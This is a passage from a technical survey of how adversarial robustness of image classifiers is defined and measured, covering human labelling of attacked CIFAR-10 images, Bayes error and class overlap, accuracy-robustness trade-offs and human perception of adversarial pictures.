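They ran the four standard attacks on their record network, which failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images and marked low or high confidence in each answer. They also labelled the untouched versions. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, with no time limit per image. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

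The three people labelled about 64 per cent of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44 per cent correctly. The people did not see the other 7,371 images. If we assume they would have labelled all of those correctly, their average over the whole test set is 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson et al. report no confidence interval, and three colleagues are too few to represent people in general. The assumption about the other 7,371 images also raises the human score. If people mislabelled 2 per cent of them, the average would fall to about 89 per cent.

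Participants would also have made some of these errors without the attack. The 2,629 images include 632 that the network mislabels even when they are unaltered. The participants' accuracy on attacked images was 25 per cent lower than on the untouched versions. If this means percentage points, they labelled about 89 per cent of the untouched versions correctly; if it means a relative drop, they labelled about 85 per cent correctly. So of the 9.5 points they lost over the whole test set, 3 or 4 came from photographs they would have got wrong anyway, and about 6 came from the attack.

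The participants' scores also do not measure human robust accuracy, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not these three people. Searching for changes that would fool the participants could lower their scores but not raise them.

### Which photographs no longer fit their label?

Because people can guess the right label for an unrecognisable picture, Bartoldson and colleagues count an attacked image as valid only if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up 7.27 per cent of the test set, less than the 10 per cent one would infer from the average human score.

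About 39 per cent of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In one, a horse now looked like a dog. The rest were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object. We can therefore divide the test set by the outcome of the attacks on the record network.

| Outcome | Test images |
|---|---|
| The network withstood all four attacks | 7,371 |
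| The network failed, and the original class was still recognisable | 1,902 |
| The network failed, and most people gave the same new label | about 284 |
| The network failed, and no class was clear | about 443 |

On this evidence, 72 per cent of the failures were the network's mistakes. In the third row, the network changed its answer the same way most people did, so it was right under the error-region test. In the last row, no label is clearly correct. Robust accuracy counts all three kinds of failure equally.

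The rule could give wrong results. An unrecognisable picture counts as valid after two lucky guesses, and some pictures counted as invalid may have been unclear or wrongly labelled before the attack.

### Why both findings can be true

Yang and colleagues measured distances between the photographs in a dataset. Label preservation concerns every picture in the neighbourhood of each photograph, and the dataset contains almost none of these pictures. Two photographs can be far apart even if the true label changes close to one of them.

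For example, suppose each image is a single pixel whose true label is "dark" below 0.5 and "bright" from 0.5 upwards, and the dataset contains only a dark image at 0.45 and a bright one at 0.9. They are 0.45 apart, more than four times a radius of 0.1. The classifier of Yang and colleagues outputs the label of the nearer image, so it switches from "dark" to "bright" at 0.675 and has a robust accuracy of 100 per cent. But an attacker who starts from 0.45 can reach 0.52, where the true label is "bright" and the classifier still outputs "dark". The ground truth is correct at 0.52 but has a robust accuracy of only 50 per cent, because its label changes within the neighbourhood of 0.45.

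The horse that came to look like a dog is one such case. People see a dog in the altered picture, although it is at most eight levels from a photograph of a horse. If we apply the definition of separation to all pictures that people can recognise, the two classes fail it, because they are at most eight levels apart, half the distance required. They satisfy it within the dataset, where every horse is at least 54 levels from every dog.

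Robust accuracy above 90 per cent is therefore mathematically possible. The altered horse is still much closer to its original than to any differently labelled photograph in the dataset, so a program that has stored the original can identify it. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the test images, and it scored 99.99 per cent. To be marked correct on the altered horse, a classifier must answer "horse" where people see a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues call perfect robustness impossible, but their evidence supports this only for classifiers trained with current methods on photographs other than the test images.

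### What the attacked images do not represent

The participants in this study saw only one picture from each neighbourhood, which an attack had selected because it fooled a robust network. A picture drawn at random from that neighbourhood usually looks like the original with faint noise. We therefore cannot infer from the study that 7 or 10 per cent of the pictures around a typical photograph are invalid.

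Laboratory studies of perception have found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so attacking a different network would have produced a different set of invalid images. The agreement between the human average and the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly a coincidence, since the ceiling is for enormous future networks and the people judged attacks on a network with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy.

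The selection also leaves out invariance examples, because the attacks searched only for pictures that change the network's answer. Some of the 7,371 photographs on which the attacks failed may have invariance examples nearby. So if we accept the participants' judgements, at least 727 test photographs have an invalid picture in their neighbourhood, although these pictures may be extremely hard to find by chance.

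### Leaving invalid images out of the score

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the test images that the standard attacks can make invalid.

| Test images counted | Record network | Estimated human average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% | 16.75 points |
| The 9,273 without an invalid version | 79.49% | 96.46% | 16.97 points |

Removing the images raises the network's score by almost six points and the human estimate by about as much, so the gap between them hardly changes. Removing them also makes 100 per cent a more reasonable target.

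A fixed list of exclusions would also be unfair to other classifiers, because the 727 images became invalid in attacks on one network. Another network might misclassify a recognisable version of one of those photographs, and the shorter test would miss that mistake. It might also misclassify invalid versions of photographs that remain in the test. To score each new classifier fairly, people would have to look at the successful attacks on it, which is slow but feasible for a few thousand images. In 2026, RobustBench still ranked the record network by its original 73.71 per cent.

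The other proposal is to design attacks that produce only valid pictures. Such attacks would have to enforce the condition f(z) = f(x) from the definition of Eykholt and colleagues, and checking it at every step would require a reliable substitute for human judgement. The same check would be useful during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show that even the weaker attack used for adversarial training can turn the horse into something people might see as either a horse or a dog, while the training procedure still rewards the network only for answering "horse". They have published some of the attacked photographs as an online quiz so that people outside the team can add their judgements.

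## Overlapping classes, where no single true label exists

All the definitions so far assume that each input has one correct label, but some images don't. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph that looks like a cat but could also be a dog seen from behind. If two kinds of animal can produce the same pixel values, no function of those values can always be correct for both.

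We can replace the single label f(x) with the conditional label probability p(k | x), the share of inputs identical to x that have label k. The Bayes classifier gives each x its most probable label. It is wrong at x with probability 1 − max p(k | x). The average of this probability over all inputs is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can have. If every label is certain, the Bayes error is 0 and the Bayes classifier agrees with f.

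### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose an input is a single number x and there are two equally likely classes. Inputs in class "+" follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1, and those in class "−" follow the same distribution with mean −1. Dividing the first density by the second gives e^(2x), so

p(+ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

This is 50 per cent at x = 0, 60 per cent at 0.2 and 98 per cent at 2. The Bayes classifier F therefore outputs "+" when x is above 0 and "−" when x is below 0. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a normally distributed number falls below the point t standard deviations above its mean.

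1. **Ordinary accuracy.** F labels a "+" input correctly if x > 0, that is, if x is less than one standard deviation below its mean. The probability is Φ(1) = 84.1 per cent. By symmetry it is the same for "−", so the Bayes error is 15.9 per cent.
2. **Robust accuracy under the corrupted-instance test.** A "+" input passes only if F answers "+" throughout its neighbourhood, which requires x > ε. The probability is Φ(1 − ε), which is Φ(0.5) = 69.1 per cent at ε = 0.5 and Φ(0) = 50 per cent at ε = 1.
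3. **Error-region risk.** This test needs a true label for z. If we take the Bayes label as the truth, F equals f everywhere and the risk is zero at every radius.

At ε = 0.5, F fails the corrupted-instance test on 30.9 per cent of inputs. It mislabels 15.9 per cent before any change, and an attacker can push another 15.0 per cent across the boundary. The error-region test counts neither group, because it treats the most probable label as correct even when the input was drawn from the other class.

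No other classifier has a higher robust accuracy at these radii. The attacker can lower every "+" input by ε and raise every "−" input by ε. The altered inputs then follow two bell curves centred on 1 − ε and −(1 − ε), and the best possible accuracy on them is Φ(1 − ε). At ε = 1 the two curves coincide, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

| ε | Robust accuracy of the Bayes classifier | Robust accuracy of always answering "+" | Error-region risk of the Bayes classifier |
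|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 50% | 0% |

Overlap alone lowers both standard and robust accuracy but doesn't create a trade-off between them. When ε is below 1, the same classifier maximizes both. When ε is above 1, the attacker can move a typical member of one class past the midpoint between the classes, and a constant classifier has higher robust accuracy than the classifier with the highest standard accuracy.

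### Is robustness at odds with accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that such a conflict can exist even when the classes hardly overlap. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

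With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature carries almost no information about the label. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the sign of x₁.

An attacker who may change each feature by ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. The average of the weak features then has mean −0.03y, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier falls to 0.13 per cent. The strong feature, x₁, would have to move by more than 1 to change sign, so the classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its accuracy of 95 per cent.

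The theorem covers every classifier. If ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy at any ε ≥ 2η is at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent. The proof uses an attack that exchanges the weak features of the two classes:

1. Call an input "agreeing" if x₁ = y and "disagreeing" if x₁ = −y. Let a and b be F's error rates on unaltered agreeing and disagreeing inputs. The ordinary error is pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ.
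2. After the attack, an agreeing input of class +1 has x₁ = +1 and weak features typical of class −1. It looks exactly like an unaltered disagreeing input of class −1.
3. F is right about the attacked input only where it would be wrong about the unaltered one. Its accuracy on attacked agreeing inputs is therefore b, and on attacked disagreeing inputs it is a.
4. Robust accuracy is thus at most pb + (1 − p)a. Since p is at least one half, this is no more than p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error.

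The result depends on the corrupted-instance test, which keeps y as the correct answer for z. In a typical attacked input, the weak features multiply the odds of the original label by e^(−18) and an agreeing strong feature multiplies them by only 19, so the odds that z has its original label are about 1 to 3.5 million. If we take the Bayes label as the truth instead of y, the attack changes the true label. The Bayes classifier is then right to change its answer, and the supposedly robust classifier that uses only x₁ is wrong, so its failures are invariance examples.

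We could also take the sign of x₁ as the truth, which would suit an observer who can't perceive the weak features. The classifier that uses x₁ is then perfectly accurate and robust, and 5 per cent of the dataset's labels are wrong. Under the error-region test, either choice of truth allows a classifier with no errors and no adversarial examples.

The attacker creates the overlap that matters, since the Bayes error before the attack is at most 0.13 per cent. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the radius is large enough to shift the weak features of one class onto those of the other. At ε = 0.01, the averaging classifier still has a robust accuracy of 97.7 per cent, higher than the strong feature achieves. If the strong feature is always right (p = 1), it gives perfect accuracy and robustness on its own at any ε below 1.

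Changing the training objective would help, but more data would not, because the theorem holds even when the distribution is fully known. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for slightly larger η, a standard linear method has over 99 per cent ordinary accuracy and under 1 per cent robust accuracy, while adversarial training of the same method gives an accuracy of p on both measures.

In their experiments, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on real images, though not always. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on untouched images fell from 92.20 to 89.64 per cent at a radius of 2/255 and to 79.57 per cent at 8/255. On MNIST, it rose slightly at a radius of 0.1, from 99.31 to 99.36 per cent, and fell to 97.37 per cent at 0.3. With very few training images, adversarial training could improve accuracy on untouched images.

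These drops don't establish that photographs resemble the model. Yang and colleagues found that the classes of CIFAR-10 are well separated, and they blame training methods for the same drops. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark but argue that networks might still rely on fragile features, so the two positions are compatible. Liu warns that confusing the definitions of robustness can produce claims that only appear to contradict each other.

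### A limit on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun try to calculate how much robustness the overlap between real classes permits. They report that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose only from 53.89 per cent in 2017 to 62.84 per cent in 2023, and they estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49 per cent. They obtained the estimate as follows:

1. They estimated how the photographs of each class are distributed with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump over every sample image and adds up the humps.
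2. They spread each class evenly over the neighbourhoods of its members, because a robust classifier must give the neighbours of x the label of x. They prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error. For the two bell curves at ε = 0.5, it raises the error from 15.9 to 16.8 per cent.
3. They gave each point its most probable label after blurring, and counted every input within ε of a differently labelled point as a failure.
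4. For the remaining inputs, they counted the probability that the most probable label is wrong.

The total error is 32.7 per cent in the body of the paper, which doesn't quite match the 67.49 per cent accuracy in the abstract. Zhang and Sun put Bayes error in the original sense at only 3.1 to 5.2 per cent for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so most of the total comes from images supposedly close to a boundary.

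The formula is not a true upper limit, as we can check on the bell curves. At ε = 0.5 it gives 68.4 per cent, but the Bayes classifier reaches 69.1. At ε = 1.5 it gives 35.8 per cent, but always answering "+" scores 50. The formula measures failures on the blurred inputs instead of the original ones, and it assumes that the classifier's boundary follows the most probable label. (This check is not from the paper.)

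Results on CIFAR-10 also cast doubt on the figure. Tsipras and colleagues had already measured 69.92 per cent accuracy under attack at 2/255. That result isn't certified, and as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, accuracy under attack is never lower than certified accuracy. But the supposed limit applies to every classifier, whether or not a verifier can prove its robustness. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues keeps 73.71 per cent accuracy under four strong attacks at 8/255, and the neighbourhoods at that radius contain the ones at 2/255. This network therefore exceeds the limit even at four times the radius, unless the attacks missed adversarial examples for more than 6 per cent of the test images.

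Certified results are also close to 67.49 per cent. One of the networks trained for certification in the 2026 verification competition reached a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent at 2/255, with another 6.58 per cent of images unresolved. Proving robustness for a quarter of these would take the network past 67.49 per cent.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives another reason why certified networks do badly. Training for certification uses loose bounds that make a network easy to verify but hurt its performance. De Palma trained such networks to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained network, and reports a significantly better balance between certified robustness and ordinary accuracy. Class overlap is the same however the network is trained, so it can't explain that improvement.

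Zhang and Sun also consider the stricter requirement that F match the true label of every neighbour as well as the label of x. No classifier can then be robust at an input whose label is uncertain, because the same x can occur with two labels. In the bell-curve example every input is uncertain to some degree, so every classifier has zero robust accuracy at any radius, and the test can't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. On Moons, an artificial dataset with two overlapping crescents, measured robust accuracy fell from 84.24 per cent to less than one in ten million.

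### Can separated photographs have overlapping classes?

The estimate is hard to reconcile with the gap of 54 grey levels between differently labelled training photographs in CIFAR-10, since a radius of 2/255 is only two levels. Zhang and Sun reply that taking or compressing a photograph loses information, so some overlap is inevitable.

Classes can overlap even when their samples are far apart. For example, a dataset could contain 10,000 colour images the size of those in CIFAR-10, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1 and every label decided by a coin toss. Two images are less than 0.9 apart under L∞ only if all 3,072 pairs of corresponding values are, which has a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁴. The classes would almost certainly look widely separated, yet the Bayes error would be 50 per cent. A finite set of images is far too sparse to show how often nearly identical images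 have different labels.

The same sparseness undermines the density estimate. In the gaps between photographs, the estimated overlap depends on the width of the humps, and the photographs provide little evidence about the right width. We therefore can't infer the amount of overlap from either the distances or the 67.49 per cent.

### How often people disagree about ordinary photographs

Another way to estimate p(k | x) is to ask many people to label the same image. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They built CIFAR-10H, the dataset Zhang and Evans used to measure label uncertainty, from 511,400 judgements by 2,571 participants, or about 51 per image. Each participant chose among the ten labels for 200 images, with an obvious image after every 20 trials to check attention. Peterson and colleagues excluded the 14 participants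 who scored below 75 per cent on these checks.

They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are small. People make too few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different objects for 50 answers per image to be informative. CIFAR-10 also contains examples close to the boundaries between categories. They argue that a single label per image is the best training target only if every other label has zero probability, which is not the case for some of these photographs.

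Zhang and Sun cite CIFAR-10H as evidence of overlap, saying that over a third of the images have no fixed label. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because occasional mistakes could produce as much disagreement. If everybody knew the right answer to every picture but clicked on the wrong button 1 per cent of the time, the probability of at least one wrong answer among 51 would be 1 − 0.99⁵¹, so about 40 per cent of images would show some disagreement. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023), a study of how to use people's votes to measure how difficult an image is to classify, found high consensus in the dataset, with a smaller number of images on which people remained uncertain.

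The disagreement about those images is real and useful. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the share of votes each label received instead of on single labels. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent, and the networks became much less confident when they were wrong. The researchers also report that the networks were more resistant to attacks.

Votes measure what people can tell from the picture, which may differ from what was in front of the camera. They also cover only the original test images. We would need label probabilities at z too to know whether a classifier should change its answer between x and z.

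### Is the change of label justified?

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, propose counting a change of label against F only when the data distribution does not justify it. A fixed radius that is too large can make a constant classifier score better than the correct one, as with the ten yes/no features. In their simplest case, only two inputs ever occur, and they are less than ε apart but have different labels.

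A fixed radius can also be too small for some points. For example, suppose the points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have one label, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have the other. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is robust at radius 0.1, the largest radius possible for the left-hand pair. The right-hand pair is 1.1 apart, so a boundary that rose to height 1.45 on that side would leave both of its points a margin of 0.55. A test at radius 0.1 does not distinguish between these two boundaries.

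Their definition therefore gives each input its own radius, taken from a version of the Bayes classifier that covers every input. Where data occur, it gives the most probable label. Elsewhere, it gives the label of the nearest region where data occur. F fails at (x, y) if either

- F(x) ≠ y, or
- the largest ball around x on which the Bayes classifier keeps its answer is not contained in the largest ball on which F keeps its own.

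In the bell-curve example, the ball around x = 2 has radius 2 and the ball around x = 0.2 has radius 0.2, so a classifier's answer may change between 0.2 and −0.1 but not between 2 and 0.5. The Bayes classifier fails only on the 15.9 per cent of inputs that it mislabels, so requiring robustness does not increase its error rate.

Chowdhury and Urner also show that a fixed radius does little harm when few inputs lie near the Bayes classifier's boundary. They define the margin rate as the share of inputs within ε of that boundary. If the margin rate is at most τ, the Bayes classifier's robust error is within τ of the lowest possible, and the most robust classifier's ordinary error is within τ of the Bayes error. For the bell curves, the margin rate is 4.8 per cent at ε = 0.1 and 24.2 per cent at ε = 0.5.

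When labels are uncertain, two classifiers can have similar error rates but disagree on many inputs. Suppose one of two labels has a probability of 51 per cent in the upper half of the space and 49 per cent in the lower half. The Bayes classifier assigns a different label to each half, but is only one percentage point more accurate than a constant classifier. Even a small perturbation radius can cancel that advantage, and the most robust classifier may then disagree with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs.

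The adaptive definition requires knowing the Bayes classifier everywhere, so Chowdhury and Urner offer a version for a labelled dataset. This version gives each example a ball whose radius is c times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most one half, balls with different labels can't overlap, because their radii add up to no more than the distance between their centres. To train a classifier, one draws random points from each ball and gives them the label of its centre.

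This version works best when the classes don't overlap. In the bell-curve example, 1.8 per cent of inputs at x = 2 belong to class "−". As the dataset grows, a "−" example will eventually appear arbitrarily close to any "+" example, so the ball's radius shrinks towards zero, although the adaptive definition requires a radius of 2. Chowdhury and Urner's proof that training on the enlarged data still leads to the right classifier covers only the case where each input determines its label and the method copies the label of the nearest example. They conjecture that the same holds for other methods.

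### Keeping the label of the nearest natural input

In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) independently defined almost the same ideal classifier, which they call the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier. It too gives the most probable label where data occur and the label of the nearest such input everywhere else. Their work differs in the region where F must keep its answer. For an input x with Bayes label "+", their region contains every z that is closer to x than to any input whose Bayes label is "−" or undecided.

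For the bell curves, the region around x = 2 is everything above 1, since a point below 1 is closer to the negative side than to 2. The region reaches only halfway to the boundary, which makes the definition easier to satisfy. We can compare the definitions on the Bayes classifier, which switches at 0, and on one that switches at 0.3.

| Measure | Switches at 0 | Switches at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 84.1% | 83.1% |
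| Robust accuracy at a fixed radius of 0.5 | 69.1% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy under the adaptive definition | 84.1% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy under the neighbourhood-preserving definition | 84.1% | 74.8% |

The second classifier fails the adaptive definition at every input above 0.3, because its answer always changes slightly sooner than the Bayes classifier's. Even a tiny error in the boundary would have this effect, so the definition is more useful for describing an ideal than for evaluating real classifiers.

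Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their ideal classifier is as accurate over these regions as the Bayes classifier is on unaltered inputs, so requiring robustness over the regions does not reduce the best achievable accuracy. They also claim that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions everywhere. This claim fails for the bell curves, where their regions extend only halfway to the boundary but the Bayes classifier gives the same answer on the whole positive side.

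The neighbourhood-preserving classifier can be learned when labels are uncertain, unlike the dataset version of the adaptive definition. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri study classification by majority vote among the k nearest of n training examples. For ordinary accuracy, k must grow without limit as n grows, while k/n shrinks to zero. To approach the neighbourhood-preserving classifier, k must also grow faster than the logarithm of n. With fewer votes, a chance cluster of minority labels can win the vote somewhere in the region, and an attacker needs only one such place. The method does not require knowing the label probabilities in advance, but the guarantee holds only as n tends to infinity and uses regions shrunk by a constant factor.

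Both ideals use the distribution of natural inputs to define which changes are justified. In the earlier example, an attack altered a photograph of a horse by at most eight grey levels until people saw a dog. If no natural photograph looks like the altered picture, both ideals give it the label of the nearest natural one, which may well be the original horse. In the dataset version of the adaptive definition with c = ½, every ball has a radius of at least 27 levels, so the required label is certainly "horse", and a classifier that answered "dog", as people do, would fail.

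## Human observers as the ground truth

Most definitions take the ground truth f from what people see. Under these definitions, if an attack alters a photograph of a horse until people see a dog, the true label has changed. But people's answers depend on how long they look, what question they are asked and which replies they may choose, so "what a person would say" does not yet define a function. Defining f this way also leaves open whether people themselves are robust.

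Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that if an adversarial example must be classified differently from how humans would judge it, no picture can be an adversarial example for a human. Testing people therefore requires a source for the true class f that is separate from the observer H. Elsayed and colleagues used the label that people had given the unaltered picture and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change the true class. This combines the corrupted-instance test with label preservation. They admit that the true class of an altered picture is hard to define, because the picture probably no longer shows a real scene.

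If the human brain resists adversarial perturbations, a robust classifier must be possible. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that if it doesn't, researchers should perhaps aim for systems that stay secure even when a classifier inside them fails.

### A picture shown for 63 milliseconds

An attacker can't compute gradients through a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on the fact that pictures that fool many networks often fool others as well. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added first layer that imitates the eye by blurring the picture away from its centre. The attack changed pixel values by up to 32 grey levels, which is four times the standard CIFAR-10 radius and enough for people to notice.

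The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. For comparison, some pictures carried the adversarial perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps its size but has almost no effect on networks.

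Participants made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright than when it was inverted. Many were tested on more than one pair of classes, giving 91 combinations of participant and pair, and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). The data seem to be the same, since the number of participants in each group matches.

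In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they chose the class the image had been altered towards significantly more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

Elsayed and colleagues conclude that their perturbations fooled hurried observers without changing the true class, because people without a time limit generally still gave the original label. Their evidence is mostly informal. They invite readers to look at the printed examples, and they asked 13 people by email about a spider that people often took for a snake when they saw it briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog task with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5 per cent with the perturbation and 8.9 per cent with the control,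 so extra time does not remove the effect entirely. They suggest that such large perturbations may hide parts of the picture that people need to tell the two animals apart.

### Small preferences with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested whether much smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, affect people. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants.

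In the first experiment, one version of a cat photograph made networks more confident of "cat" and the other made them less confident. Participants chose the higher-confidence version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. In the second experiment, both versions showed something other than a cat. One carried a perturbation towards "cat" and the other carried the mirror image of that perturbation. Participants chose the version perturbed towards "cat" 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

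The third experiment compared perturbations towards two different classes, and participants again showed a preference of 5 to 7 points. For example, they might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. Their choices depended on which class the question named, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

The effect is far weaker in people than in networks. In the third experiment at 2 grey levels, people chose the expected picture 52 per cent of the time, while a network that was not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

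These results would not count as human errors under any of the three tests for an adversarial example. Someone who finds one omelette slightly more cat-like still calls both of them omelettes, so H(z) = H(x) = f(z). The perturbation shifts something like a score without changing the label. Participants who had to classify single pictures made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16 grey levels, twice the standard CIFAR-10 radius, so it was reasonable to assume that these perturbations preserve the label.

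### Perturbations computed from robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. Their 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal.

Each picture had 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and the main results concern L2 changes of up to 30. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising a picture. A change of 30 spread evenly across the picture moves every value by about 20 grey levels. For pictures of this size, the standard L∞ radius of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most about 12, so these results do not carry over directly to that radius.

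Perturbations from an ordinary network barely affected people's answers. With perturbations from a network trained at an L2 radius of 3, about 90 per cent of answers differed from the original class. Someone who recognised nothing and guessed among nine options would also miss the original class 89 per cent of the time, so this figure alone does not show that people saw a different animal.

In a second, more informative experiment, the attack aimed at one of the other eight classes, and participants chose that class 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target class, within the same distance limit, had no effect. When the attack started from random noise, participants chose the target class 70 per cent of the time, although some of the resulting pictures were unconvincing.

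| Experiment | Size of change | Viewing time | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | L∞, 32 grey levels | 63 or 71 ms, then masks | Which of two classes? | Error rate 4 to 9 points above the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | L∞, 2 to 16 grey levels | Unlimited | Which picture is more like the class? | 3 to 7 points above chance |
| Gaziv and colleagues | L2, 30 | 200 ms, no mask | Which of nine classes? | 60% chose the attacker's class |

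Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the difference between the 2018 and 2023 results to the networks under attack. They say that pictures made with ordinary networks fool people only when time is short, while pictures made with robust networks may mislead people even with extra time. The untimed errors on cats and dogs suggest that the first claim is a little too strong. On the second claim, Gaziv and colleagues found that viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, but 800 milliseconds is still brief. The untimed check on CIFAR-10 is better evidence, because people often could not recover the original label.

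People are not robust at an L2 radius of 30 if the original label counts as correct. Nobody knows how much smaller a change would be enough, because every attack so far has targeted a network rather than the human observer. Gaziv and colleagues found that a change had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on a comparable robust network. They treat their results as lower bounds on human sensitivity, since researchers with a better model of human vision might find smaller changes that work.

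### The question and the answers on offer

People can give different labels for the same picture depending on the question they are asked. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that machines give adversarial pictures, including some that resemble television static. A person who correctly guesses that a machine will label a patch of static "robin" doesn't necessarily see a robin. These guesses are evidence about F(z), and using them as f(z) would make many of the machine's mistakes correct by definition.

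Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, dispute how far humans and classifiers agree on adversarial images. They found that agreement was weak and highly variable, and they attribute what agreement there was to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell to near chance.

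More recent evidence on photographs at the standard radius is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks at 8/255 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw. An audience shown two of these pictures and a short list of possible classes consistently gave the model's wrong answers. Because the test used only two pictures and a restricted list, it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

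Robust networks may not be a good substitute for human judges, even though attacks on them also mislead people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) rejects that inference in its title. Earlier results from Gaziv and colleagues also suggest caution, because their robust networks changed their answers at about half the distance at which people did.

### Three readings of one altered picture

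Suppose a photograph x of a spider is altered to produce z, and an observer calls z a snake. The true label may have changed, the observer may have made a mistake, or the picture may have become ambiguous. Each possibility leads to a different judgment of the observer and of any classifier that labelled x correctly.

| Reading | f(z) | Observer who answers "snake" | Classifier that switches to "snake" | Classifier that keeps "spider" |
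|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true label changed | snake | Right | Justified change | Invariance example |
| The observer erred | spider | Wrong | Adversarial example | Right |
| The picture became ambiguous | none | Neither right nor wrong | Not counted | Not counted |

In all three rows, robust accuracy penalises the classifier that switches and rewards the one that keeps "spider".

One way to choose between the readings is to let more people look for longer. If they return to "spider", the first observer was wrong, which is how Elsayed and colleagues interpret their results. If they settle on "snake", the label has changed. If they disagree or cannot decide, the picture is ambiguous. Gaziv and colleagues' 60 per cent figure is an average over many pictures, so it probably includes both pictures that clearly show a new animal and pictures that show nothing definite.

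This procedure assumes that f describes the picture rather than the object photographed. A zoologist who wants to know what was in front of the camera would still call z a spider even if every viewer called it a snake. Either choice is reasonable, but an experiment with viewers can't decide between them. Elsayed and colleagues accept that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than human labels.

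### What "I do not know" changes

None of the three main experiments let participants decline to answer. Diochnos and colleagues remark that the pictures used by Elsayed and colleagues are confusing enough to make "I do not know" a very plausible answer. Suppose 100 people glance at an altered picture of a cat. Seventy see a cat, ten see a dog and twenty cannot tell. If the twenty must choose between cat and dog, they will split about evenly, and the experimenter will record about 20 errors although only ten people saw a dog.

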